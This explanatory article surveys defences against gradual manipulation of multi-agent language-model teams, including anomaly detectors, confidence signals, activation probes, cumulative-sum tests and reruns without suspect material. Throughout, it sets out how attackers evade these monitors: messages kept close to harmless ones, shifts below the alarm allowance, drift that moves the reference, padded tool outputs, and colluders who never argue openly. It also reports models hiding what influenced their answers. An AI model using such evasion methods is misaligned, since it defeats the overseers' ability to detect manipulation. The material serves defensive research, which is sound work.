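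The defence reduced the share of false, unsupported claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. Verification was the most useful component, reducing false claims to 8.9% on its own. But its benefit depended on a reliable verifier. When Jamshidi randomly changed 30% of its decisions, the share of false claims with the full defence rose to 11.9%, no better than with no defence.

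Without the defence, single-model teams had false-claim rates of 14.8% for GPT-5.3, 10.4% for Qwen and 8.8% for DeepSeek. Their average, 11.3%, is slightly lower than the mixed team's 11.8%, so mixing models did not visibly reduce false claims. The rates don't show how often agents made the same mistake, which is what matters for judging their agreement.

The study is weak evidence because its figures are inconsistent. The rate of false claims without an attack or a defence is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another. Jamshidi reports that false claims grew by a factor of 1.12 between the first and last rounds of a coordinated attack, but the round-by-round figures imply 1.58. The reported total of 31,608 answers is also too low. Six agents answering every question for five rounds would produce 39,510 in a single run, and the paper describes 100 runs of each configuration. One table lists a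 model that does not appear in the experimental set-up. The results are consistent with outside verification helping, but the reported size of the benefit is unreliable.

### An audit record for every change

Li, Wang and colleagues propose that agents record every change to a conclusion that guides their actions. The record should show what changed, what evidence supported the change, whether the source was reliable, and whether the new conclusion may enter memory or pass to other agents. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject changes that have little supporting evidence but seem to exploit a weakness in the reader.

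Such a record could make the supplier team's drift easier to see:

| Question | Entry for one handoff |
|---|---|
| What changed? | "Inspection with findings" became "minor findings", and the estimate rose from 36% to 43% |
| On what evidence? | No new document |
| From which source? | A teammate's summary of the spring inspection report |
| May it spread? | Not until someone has checked it against the report |

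A reviewer could stop a seven-point rise because its evidence entry was empty, without having to judge whether the rise looked suspicious. The rule would also delay some honest corrections, such as when an agent notices an error in its own reasoning without reading anything new. An agent could also fill in the record dishonestly, so a separate program would need to compare the agent's entries with the documents the agent received.

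The proposal's abstract reports no experimental results and lists false positives and scale among the practical difficulties. Separate studies have tested parts of the idea. A study by He and colleagues showed that a program can follow the consequences of a retraction when the links are correct, but that models often mislabel the turns where beliefs change in a natural conversation. Xie and colleagues showed that blocking unsupported claims can stop one definite falsehood from spreading. Neither group measured whether a system can tell independent sources from repeated ones, the judgement that exposed the false premise in the five-claim example.

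## Can detectors of unusual messages find it?

Detectors of unusual messages work well against attackers who stand out from the team, but they have done poorly against attackers whose messages resemble everyone else's. The operator records the agents' messages and measures how far each one departs from normal. This is appealing because it requires no inspection report or other outside evidence.

### From messages to an anomaly score

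Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, presented such a detector for teams of language-model agents. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, and Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, followed with detectors that work in the same four steps:

1. An encoder turns each agent's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of similar texts.
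2. A second model combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours in the communication graph, a record of the team's topology.
3. A scoring function rates how unusual the result is.
4. The system cuts off agents with suspicious scores, so that the others stop receiving their messages.

The three detectors differ mainly in what they learn from and how they use earlier rounds.

| Detector | Training material | Use of earlier rounds | Treatment of a suspect |
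|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Discussions with labelled attackers | Combines an agent's past and present messages | Cuts the links from it to others |
| GUARDIAN | The discussion it is monitoring, without labels | Analyses the sequence of rounds | Removes the agent with the highest score |
| BlindGuard | Harmless discussions, with noise added to some embeddings | Uses only the current responses | Cuts its links in both directions |

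Miao and colleagues object that labelled attackers are scarce and that a detector trained on them may miss new kinds of attack. BlindGuard therefore creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to harmless embeddings. Random noise probably imitates gradual manipulation poorly, because a softened summary differs from an honest one slightly and in a consistent direction.

BlindGuard gives an agent a high score if its representation is very different from those of the other agents. Like any comparison between agents, this can flag an honest dissenter, which BlindGuard would then cut off.

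GUARDIAN compresses the record of the discussion, tries to reconstruct the latest round from the compressed version, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. It keeps training as the discussion continues, leaving out agents it has already removed. A manipulator that goes undetected in the first rounds therefore influences what GUARDIAN treats as normal in later ones.

Using earlier rounds did not always help GUARDIAN in Zhou and colleagues' own tests. On mathematics problems where agents could spread one another's mistakes, accuracy with GUARDIAN fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven. A version that used only the current round stayed between 49% and 54% in teams of three to seven.

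Early results against attackers were encouraging. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard lowered the success rate of injected prompts by 21 to 22 percentage points on two sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN with GPT-4o in a setup where one of four agents was an attacker. It raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 70.2% to 81.5%.

### Why messages close to harmless ones get through

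Zhang, Zheng and Chen argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) that results like these may depend on the attackers' style. In the earlier tests, attackers tended to argue forcefully while honest agents exchanged short statements about the task. A detector could do well on those tests by recognising the forceful style and still miss a calm, misleading message.

They support this argument with a theorem about any detector that accepts a message when its score is zero or higher. It needs two quantities. The margin, γ (gamma), is the lowest score that any harmless message receives. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between embeddings. If d is the distance from a message to the nearest harmless one, then:

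score ≥ γ − L × d

The right-hand side is zero or higher whenever d is at most γ/L, so the detector must accept every message within that distance of a harmless one.

If γ is 2 and L is 10, the guaranteed distance is 0.2. A misleading message at a distance of 0.15 scores at least 2 − 10 × 0.15 = 0.5 and passes. At a distance of 0.3, the lower bound on the score is −1, so the detector may or may not catch the message.

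A wider margin gives an attacker a larger zone in which to avoid detection. Training on obvious attackers can produce a wide margin, because the detector can separate the two groups without learning exactly where harmless messages end. The operator could accept only messages that score at least 1, which would halve the guaranteed distance to 0.1 but cause more false alarms when honest agents wrote something slightly unfamiliar.

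The theorem does not prove that an effective misleading message exists inside the zone, which depends on what the encoder captures. For example, "the inspection produced minor findings" and "the inspection produced serious findings" have the same subject and differ by one word, so an encoder may place them close together even though they support opposite decisions.

Zhang and colleagues measured these distances in discussions among agents, with smaller numbers meaning more similar texts. Messages from an obvious attacker were 0.236 from honest ones on average, and those from a gradual attacker were 0.176 away. Honest agents who disagreed with each other in the gradual case were 0.152 apart, so the gradual attacker looked only slightly more unusual than an ordinary dissenter.

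### Accuracy under a gradual attack

The researchers tested three attacks whose messages stay close to harmless ones. One of them gradually moves the group towards a wrong answer over several rounds. The table shows how often teams running Llama-3.1-8B answered MMLU questions correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
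| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Confidence-based defence | 68.0% | 62.4% | 62.8% |

The gradual attack lowered the undefended team's accuracy by 28.4 percentage points. G-Safeguard recovered 6.8 of those points, compared with a gain of 21 points against the obvious attack. GUARDIAN helped against the obvious attack, but under the gradual one it left accuracy four points lower than with no defence. A detector can lower accuracy by removing honest agents, which gives the attacker a larger share of the discussion. Small differences may be due to chance, since accuracy also varied by three points without an attack.

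When the team had no defence, the obvious attack did more damage than the gradual one. A manipulator who chooses the gradual method gives up some influence to be harder to detect.

On school mathematics problems with the model Qwen3-4B, embedding detectors recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks. The three attacks that stay close to harmless messages reduced average accuracy from 91.2% to 80.6%. G-Safeguard restored it to 89.3% and GUARDIAN to 87.1%, close to the confidence-based defence's 90.5%. How well embedding detectors work therefore depends on the task and the model as well as on the attack.

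### Confidence as a second signal

Zhang and colleagues' own defence ignores what a message is about and measures how certain the model was while writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model was:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of one possible token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The defence averages only the highest entropies in the message, so that the many predictable tokens do not hide a few uncertain ones, and it treats a high average as low confidence.

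The system can then block messages whose confidence falls below a threshold, or attach the confidence score to each message and tell the other agents to give less weight to uncertain ones. Both methods rely on earlier findings that models tend to be less certain when their answers are wrong.

The confidence-based defence restored nearly all the accuracy that the gradual attack had removed. It was less effective against the other two attacks that stay close to harmless messages, where accuracy reached only 48.6% and 46.8%. G-Safeguard achieved 44.2% against the second of these, so the advantage there was small. Averaged over all three attacks, the confidence-based defence raised MMLU accuracy from 38.8% to 52.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.1% to 74.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 64.5% to 71.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

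#### How the signal fades

Both signals weaken as the discussion continues. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each signal separated attackers from honest agents in each round. The scores appear to be AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, and they are averaged over all three attacks, not just the gradual one.

| Round | Embedding signal, no pruning | Confidence signal, no pruning | Embedding signal, with pruning | Confidence signal, with pruning |
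|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Pruning blocks low-confidence messages before they reach other agents. Without it, the confidence signal was almost useless by the third round, and the embedding signal was weak from the start. Against obvious attacks, both signals stayed at 0.86 or higher.

The signals fade because honest agents start to repeat the attacker's claims, so their messages come to resemble the attacker's. The conflicting claims make honest agents sound less certain. These changes also make it harder to combine weak warning signs over several rounds, or to tell from the messages which agent introduced a claim.

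In the supplier team, an early alarm would therefore come while the messages still differ enough to show which agent began softening the inspection report. By the team's second pass through the file, all five agents may be writing about "minor findings" in the same tone.

#### How the topology shortens the window

An attacker's claim reaches more agents at once in a densely connected team, so the contrast between attacker and honest agents disappears sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that this contrast first fell below a set threshold in the third round in a chain, but in the first round in a fully connected group. The attack succeeded in 18% of cases in the chain and 48% in the fully connected group.

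Randomly linked teams showed the same pattern. When each possible link had a 10% chance of existing, the signal lasted until the third round and the attack succeeded in 16% of cases. With a 90% chance, the signal fell below the threshold in the first round and the attack succeeded in 41% of cases.

A star network fell between the chain and the fully connected group, with a window of two rounds and a success rate of 22%. That result probably depends on the attacker's position in the network, as results did in Abedini and colleagues' experiments.

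Removing links would give a detector more time, but it would also prevent honest agents from correcting one another. In the supplier team, the agent with the inspection report can challenge a false summary only if the others read its messages.

#### When confidence misleads

The comparison between the defences was uneven because Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks to evade detectors that use embeddings, not confidence. A fair test of the confidence-based defence would include an attacker who knew about it and tried to appear certain. Without that test, the 62.8% accuracy under the gradual attack is best read as a result against an attacker who was not trying to evade this defence.

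A misleading message may have low entropy even if no one tries to lower it. If the supplier's website states plainly that it has repaired the faults, an honest agent can summarise the page with little uncertainty. The entropy reflects how hard the summary was to write, not whether the website is truthful. Conversely, an honest agent that struggles to explain why the repair claim lacks evidence could write a less certain message, and the system might block the warning.

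The defence also needs the token probabilities from each agent's model. Some commercial services provide them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o-mini in these tests, but an operator may be unable to get them for an outside supplier's agent. A manipulator who controls the software that reports the probabilities could also falsify them.

All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and every task was a question with one correct answer. A supplier recommendation involves several uncertain judgements, and careful analysis may legitimately contain more uncertainty than a slogan. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore don't show what threshold would work for such a recommendation, or how many honest warnings that threshold would block.

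### Detectors that read the models' activations

More recent detectors examine models' internal activity instead of their messages. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes one that uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a model's input affects the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, untrustworthy messages from other agents produced strong responses in more of the model's attention components. This method requires access to the receiving model but not to the sending one.

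*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, which averages the activations from harmless runs to get a reference for normal behaviour. After each response, it measures how far the agent's activations are from this average and flags the agent if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested AcMAS on teams running GPT-OSS-20B with five sets of tasks. The attacks placed misleading text in agents' inputs, false information in their memories, or harmful instructions in the output of their tools. They compromised up to 40% of the agents. Some teams worked in synchronised rounds, while in others each agent acted when its part of the task was ready.

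Xu and colleagues report performance as an F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most attackers and most of its alarms are genuine. In synchronised teams, AcMAS averaged 0.94, compared with about 0.71 for G-Safeguard and 0.56 for BlindGuard. In the other teams, which lack the regular rounds that G-Safeguard's graph assumes, AcMAS scored 0.93, while G-Safeguard fell to about 0.43.

AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of the harmless cases, far fewer than the other detectors did, but this could still be too many for repeated use. If errors were independent and the rate were 5%, ten checks per supplier assessment would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless assessments.

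#### A reference that moves with the team

Some of the misleading texts that Xu and colleagues tested were plausible and contained no command, so they are more relevant to gradual manipulation than overt injections are. But the researchers leave attacks that slowly shift the activations as an open problem.

The way AcMAS updates its reference could make such attacks easier. In synchronised teams, it updates the reference after every round, giving 70% of the weight to the old reference and 30% to the latest responses from agents it classifies as normal. The original reference's weight falls to 34% after three rounds and to less than 3% after ten. A manipulator whose steps are all classified as normal could slowly move the reference as well as the team.

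Xu and colleagues suggest updating the reference only with responses that the detector has classified as harmless. This would not stop a gradual attack in which the detector classifies every response as harmless. A fixed reference would not drift, but performance suffered without updates, with F1 falling from 0.95 to 0.87 in one test. An operator might keep both a fixed and an updated reference and raise an alarm when they differ too much, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

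#### Exposure to an instruction or a decision to follow it

A detector may react to what an agent has read rather than to what it does. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this with committees of three to eight agents running Qwen3-14B. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the committee towards an option that the evidence did not support. Others received the same instruction with a note saying that they had decided to refuse it, and they did refuse.

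Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection part of AcMAS because its code was not available. Their version flagged 88% of the agents told to collude, but also 85% of those that refused. It flagged 76% of agents that had a private but honest reason to coordinate, and 19% of ordinary agents, which had no special instruction. Its AUROC was 0.93 for separating colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.57 for separating colluders from those that refused.

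Another approach uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trained probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. Mohsin and Rahman applied this method to their committees, where it separated colluders from refusers no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found a similar gap between exposure and action in single agents. Its probes detected injected instructions with an AUROC above 0.9 across eight models, but the agents remained vulnerable to them.

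Detecting exposure is still useful when an operator doesn't know that an agent has received a hidden instruction. It is less useful for the brake-parts team, where an honest agent may read a softened summary but no hidden instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instruction but could choose whether to follow it. When trained with additional harmless examples, this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its most common false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly.

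Reading the messages more carefully would not have closed the gap. A classifier with a record of every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of all attempts at the same false-alarm rate. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the intended option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, however, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. A manipulator usually has to show other agents something to change their minds.

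## Can weak warning signs be added up over time?

A detector can add up weak warning signs if manipulated steps score slightly higher than harmless ones on average. In the supplier team, no single handoff moves the estimate far enough to justify an alarm, but all ten move it in the same direction. Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and the statistician E. S. Page published a widely used solution in 1954.

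### The cumulative-sum test

Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a single running total:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + s(t) − k)

The total G starts at 0. At each step t, the test adds the step's suspicion score, s(t), and subtracts an allowance, k, so that harmless steps usually add nothing to the total. The alarm sounds when G reaches a threshold, A.

In the supplier case, s can be the unsupported shift in log-odds, which is 0.277 at each handoff. With k = 0.1 and A = 1, each handoff adds 0.177 to the total, which reaches 1.06 and triggers the alarm at the sixth of the ten handoffs. The team's estimate is then 57%, and the manufacturer still has time to reread the inspection report.

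CUSUM's total can't fall below zero, so a quiet period can't offset later warning signs. After ten harmless handoffs that each score 0, a plain sum would stand at −1 and wouldn't raise an alarm until the manipulator's twelfth step. CUSUM would still raise one at the sixth.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. The table assumes that harmless scores follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each score is independent of the last. The final column comes from a standard approximation for a test that runs continuously.

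| Threshold A | Handoff at which the alarm sounds | Team's estimate by then | Harmless handoffs per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3rd | 36% | About 70 |
| 0.8 | 5th | 50% | About 340 |
| 1.0 | 6th | 57% | About 940 |
| 1.5 | 9th | 75% | About 11,600 |

Raising k also reduces false alarms but delays detection. With k = 0.2, each manipulated handoff adds only 0.077, and the total reaches 0.77 by the end of the file.

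### Staying below the allowance

Shifts smaller than k per handoff never add to the total. A manipulator who shifts the estimate by 0.09 per handoff can move it from 20% to 80% in 31 handoffs while the total stays at zero. Pauses also help the manipulator avoid detection. If the manipulator makes the original ten steps but leaves a harmless handoff between consecutive steps, the total peaks at 0.87, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

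The test still limits how fast a manipulator can shift the estimate. Over n steps, the unsupported shift must stay below A + nk to avoid an alarm. For ten handoffs with the settings above, that limit is 2.0, enough to raise the estimate from 20% to just under 65%. Reaching 80% without an alarm would take more handoffs. The limit is only as reliable as the likelihood ratios used to calculate the scores.

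The reference, meaning the amount of movement treated as normal, matters as much as the allowance. Suppose the operator uses the team's average movement over the last three handoffs as the reference and subtracts it from each new score. The first manipulated handoff stands out, but by the fourth the average has risen to 0.277 and the adjusted score is zero. The total peaks at 0.26 and returns to zero by the sixth handoff, when a test with a fixed reference would have raised the alarm.

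### Teams that change for good reasons

Operators have reason to let the reference change, because agents are supposed to learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulated team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini. The agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. They compared embeddings of the agents' answers and reduced the whole team's state to one number per round. They raised an alarm when this number was too many standard deviations from its average in a reference period.

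Ordinary learning soon caused repeated false alarms when the reference period was fixed. The false alarms largely stopped when the reference moved to cover the latest 200 rounds. But when the researchers made one agent start giving a set phrase instead of real answers, the moving reference caught the agent only if its behavior changed quickly. An agent that raised its rate of bad answers to 75% over ten rounds set off the alarm, while one that took 800 rounds to reach the same rate stayed mostly within the limits.

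The slow attack also did more lasting harm. Honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply under the fast attack and then partly recovered, but it declined gradually under the slow attack and settled at a lower level.

Helm and colleagues then ran 100 simulations each of a fast attack, a slower one and no attack, replacing the language model with a simple program to save money. At the least sensitive setting, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that once a lasting change fills the reference period, the chance of an alarm falls back to the ordinary false-alarm rate. CUSUM has a similar problem when its reference moves, because a slow attack becomes part of the reference. A fixed reference prevents this, but CUSUM then also adds up the changes caused by honest learning.

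Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. Their own monitor uses only agents' answers, so it cannot show why an answer changed. They expect the same trade-off even for monitors that can read agents' reasoning and memory, but they leave this as an open question. A detector for the supplier team could do better than their monitor by scoring only the unsupported shift, although a manipulator could still evade it by withholding unfavourable documents.

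### When the score carries no signal

Adding scores helps because, over n independent steps, a small average difference between attacks and harmless runs grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows in proportion to √n. If the difference in a single step is one-tenth the size of the random variation, it is almost invisible at first, but after 100 steps the two are equal. If the average difference is zero, it stays at zero however many steps the detector adds.

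*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) reports both outcomes in tests on single agents that use tools. Corll inserted weak malicious instructions into recordings of harmless runs and tied each instruction to an action the agent had taken. For example, an instruction might tell a coding agent to send its files to an outside address. Two classifiers scored each piece of text, one by its character patterns and the other by its similarity to known attacks, and the detector kept the higher score.

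A score of 0.50 was enough to trigger an alarm by itself. Corll set k at the median score of harmless text, which was about 0.43. An instruction therefore added to the total without setting off an immediate alarm only if it scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

In the first test, the instructions were about copying code to outside repositories. Corll compared how much these instructions and harmless insertions raised each run's highest total. The attack raised it more in 17 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.708. The same comparison using each run's highest single score gave an AUROC of only 0.417, so the advantage came from adding up scores rather than from one conspicuous instruction.

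Accumulation failed in the second test, which used other actions, such as downloading files. The attack instructions scored about 0.39 to 0.43, slightly lower than many of the harmless insertions. They added nothing to the highest total in any of the three attack runs that qualified for the comparison, and the AUROC was 0.167. No value of k made the attacks accumulate more than the harmless insertions. Lowering k to 0.25 produced an apparent AUROC of 0.889 for whole runs, but that total mostly reflected the runs' length and their scores before any insertion.

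The positive result comes from four attack runs on three tasks, and Corll reports no false-alarm rate for it. He also warns against counting several models' attempts at the same task as independent evidence, because the attempts share the task's structure. The negative result is more useful to an operator. If a detector of unusual messages gives "minor findings" the same score as an honest summary, adding ten such scores will not expose the manipulation. In a team, the scores may also stop being informative after the first rounds, as the embedding scores did when honest agents began repeating the attacker's claims.

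### Accumulating risk in a conversation

CUSUM has a longer record of results in conversations with one model. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *SafeDream* to detect jailbreaks in which a user gradually leads a model to produce content it should refuse. They chose CUSUM partly because it provably minimises detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that scores change suddenly from one known pattern to another, but a gradual manipulator can choose the pace.

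Before each reply, SafeDream uses a small trained network to convert the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model under attack, into a risk score. It converts this score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. When the total approaches the alarm threshold, SafeDream also simulates three more turns of the conversation, using messages from known attacks in some simulations and harmless messages in others. If the attack messages would increase the total much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

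The researchers tested it on three collections of jailbreak conversations, each paired with harmless conversations on the same topics. "Warning" is the average number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
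| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

As expected, removing CUSUM increased the average warning on XGuard-Train to 1.49 turns and detection to 93.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 13.8%.

Some of the other comparisons are inconsistent. A version that simulated only attacks detected fewer attacks than the full system and raised three times as many false alarms, yet the two have almost the same F1 score, which is impossible on the same conversations. Yan and colleagues report that a network judging each turn independently performed close to chance, but in another test, a version they also describe as judging single turns detected 83% of attacks with 9.8% false alarms. It is therefore unclear how much individual turns reveal.

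The order of the turns seems to matter, because shuffling them reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. A detector that compares successive turns can use information that no single turn contains. In the supplier case, such a detector could give CUSUM a useful score for softened wording, which a detector that scores each message separately could not.

Monitoring a team means choosing between separate totals for each agent and one shared total, a choice that neither Corll nor Yan and colleagues had to make. In the supplier team, each of the five agents makes two of the ten shifts. With the settings above, a separate total for each agent would reach at most 0.35, well below the alarm threshold. A shared total would reach the threshold at the sixth handoff, but it would also add up every agent's harmless variation and would not identify which agent started the drift.

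### Reading the whole history

Security researchers call an attack "salami slicing" when it divides a harmful goal into steps that each look acceptable. One defence is cumulative auditing, in which a monitor rereads the whole history at every turn and judges the combined effect.

CUSUM reduces each handoff to a number, so it can miss two messages that look harmless separately but suspicious together. A cumulative audit keeps the content of the messages, so an auditor could compare the tenth summary with the first and check what evidence, if any, supported changing "failed inspection" to "minor findings".

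An auditor that rereads the whole history at each handoff has to process more text. For ten handoffs of equal length, reading each message once means reading ten messages, while rereading the history each time means reading 55. For 100 handoffs, the totals are 100 and 5,050. A history that persuaded the team may also persuade the auditor, so the audit still needs the original documents.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, audits a single agent in a similar way. At each step, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

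#### Learning from complete action sequences

A trained detector can also process a complete run in one pass. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) does this for single agents that encounter malicious instructions in tool output. Its detector converts each step's tool, stated reasoning, inputs and result into an embedding, then adds simple facts, such as whether the agent sent something to an address outside the user's contacts. A small neural network processes the steps together and predicts whether the attack succeeded, where it entered and which actions it affected.

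In a test on 1,722 runs, DriftNet detected 98.5% of successful attacks. It flagged 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs, 2.9% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack.

DriftNet's advantage was largest when the attack left few traces. Some agents read the malicious instruction, continued with their task and acted on the instruction several steps later. DriftNet caught 93.2% of these cases, compared with 17.1% for a simple classifier that counted features such as suspicious words and outside recipients.

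We can learn little about slow persuasion from these results. The runs had only 3 to 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test longer ones or an attacker who knew about the detector. Also, a hijacked agent takes actions for the attacker, whereas the supplier team continues its assigned task but reaches the wrong answer.

A single language model wrote all the runs, which may have made them easier to classify. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that fictional users and companies often appeared only in attacked runs or only in unattacked ones. Looking up these identities alone correctly classified 86.9% of the test runs. DriftNet's added facts exclude these identities, but its embeddings could still reflect them.

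### How well do published scores hold up?

A detector can score well on a balanced test and still be unusable in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of their mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper then tested several detectors on single-agent runs with rarer attacks, unfamiliar tools and a different benchmark.

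#### Rare attacks

If p is the share of runs that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless runs, so about 9% of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

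The table applies the formula to published detection and false-alarm rates. The logistic regression is a simple classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained on which tools an agent called and how it used them. AgentDrift is the collection of synthetic runs used for DriftNet, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs of commercial models. The detectors were tested on different data, so the table can't be used to rank them.

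| Detector and test data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms if 2% of runs are attacks | Genuine alarms if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% | 6% |
| SafeDream, XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 19% | 1% |
| Logistic regression, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 8% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 10% | 0.5% |
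| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% | 2% |

The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879, yet at a 2% attack rate it raises about 12 false alarms for every genuine one. The share of alarms that are genuine would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, but 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. A team that often handles security warnings or unusual payments could therefore get far more false alarms than a published average suggests.

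#### Unseen tools

To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some familiar ones during testing. A neural network that used the order of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 when no names were hidden and 0.674 when all were. A simpler classifier that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. Once names were hidden in about half the tool calls, the detectors that relied on them no longer outperformed the simpler classifier.

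Hiding every tool name also made the alarm threshold fail, raising the neural network's false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794. An operator that gives its agents new tools would need to retest its detector, even if the attacks stayed the same.

#### A different benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same methods reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo itself, so AgentDojo did contain patterns they could learn.

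The detectors seem to have learned much of what they knew from the way each benchmark was written. In the AgentDrift training runs, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. The researchers rebuilt DriftNet's design because its code was not available, and their version fell from 0.998 to 0.481. This casts doubt on how well DriftNet's results would carry over to other benchmarks, though the original might behave differently.

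An attacker can also exploit such shortcuts. Several detectors had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacked runs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each malicious output, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the neural network's from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether agents would still follow the longer messages.

AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both language models. This may be because it checks whether actions serve the user's request and never reads the tool outputs. The result may be optimistic, however, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. Its false-alarm rate was also unstable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift.

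An operator would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents' ordinary work, which takes a lot of data when attacks are rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 harmless runs without a single false alarm. A manufacturer that assesses 200 suppliers a year would take 15 years to collect that many runs.

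## Can a second run without the suspect material reveal it?

A second run can reveal influence if the operator knows what to remove and can repeat the task often enough. The team does the task with a suspect message, memory or source, then again without it. A consistent difference between the conclusions shows the material's influence, whatever the agents wrote about their reasons.

A second run without the suspect material doesn't rely on the agents to say what influenced them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which thoughts inserted into models' reasoning traces changed their answers, but the models generally didn't acknowledge this when asked.

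### Measuring the effect

The effect is a difference between two averages:

Effect = average outcome with the material − average outcome without it

The outcome can be a number, such as the team's final estimate, or a yes-or-no result recorded as 1 or 0, in which case the averages are rates. The 54-point effect of eight reversals in Laurmaa's main experiment is a difference of this kind.

The two runs have to match in everything except the suspect material. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which tests whether a provider can steer an agent's choices, changed only the provider's content between conditions, with 144 test cases in each. It kept the task, the user's profile, the facts about each option and their order the same. If the clean runs had also used a newer model, the difference in results would have combined the effect of the content with the effect of the model.

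One pair of runs is rarely enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the brake-parts team recommends the supplier in the original run and rejects it in a run without the suspect material, the recommendation might have changed even with the material included.

### How many runs it takes

To tell two rates, p₁ and p₂, apart, an operator needs roughly this many runs in each condition:

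n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so 5% of tests on material with no effect would appear to find one. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation between runs.

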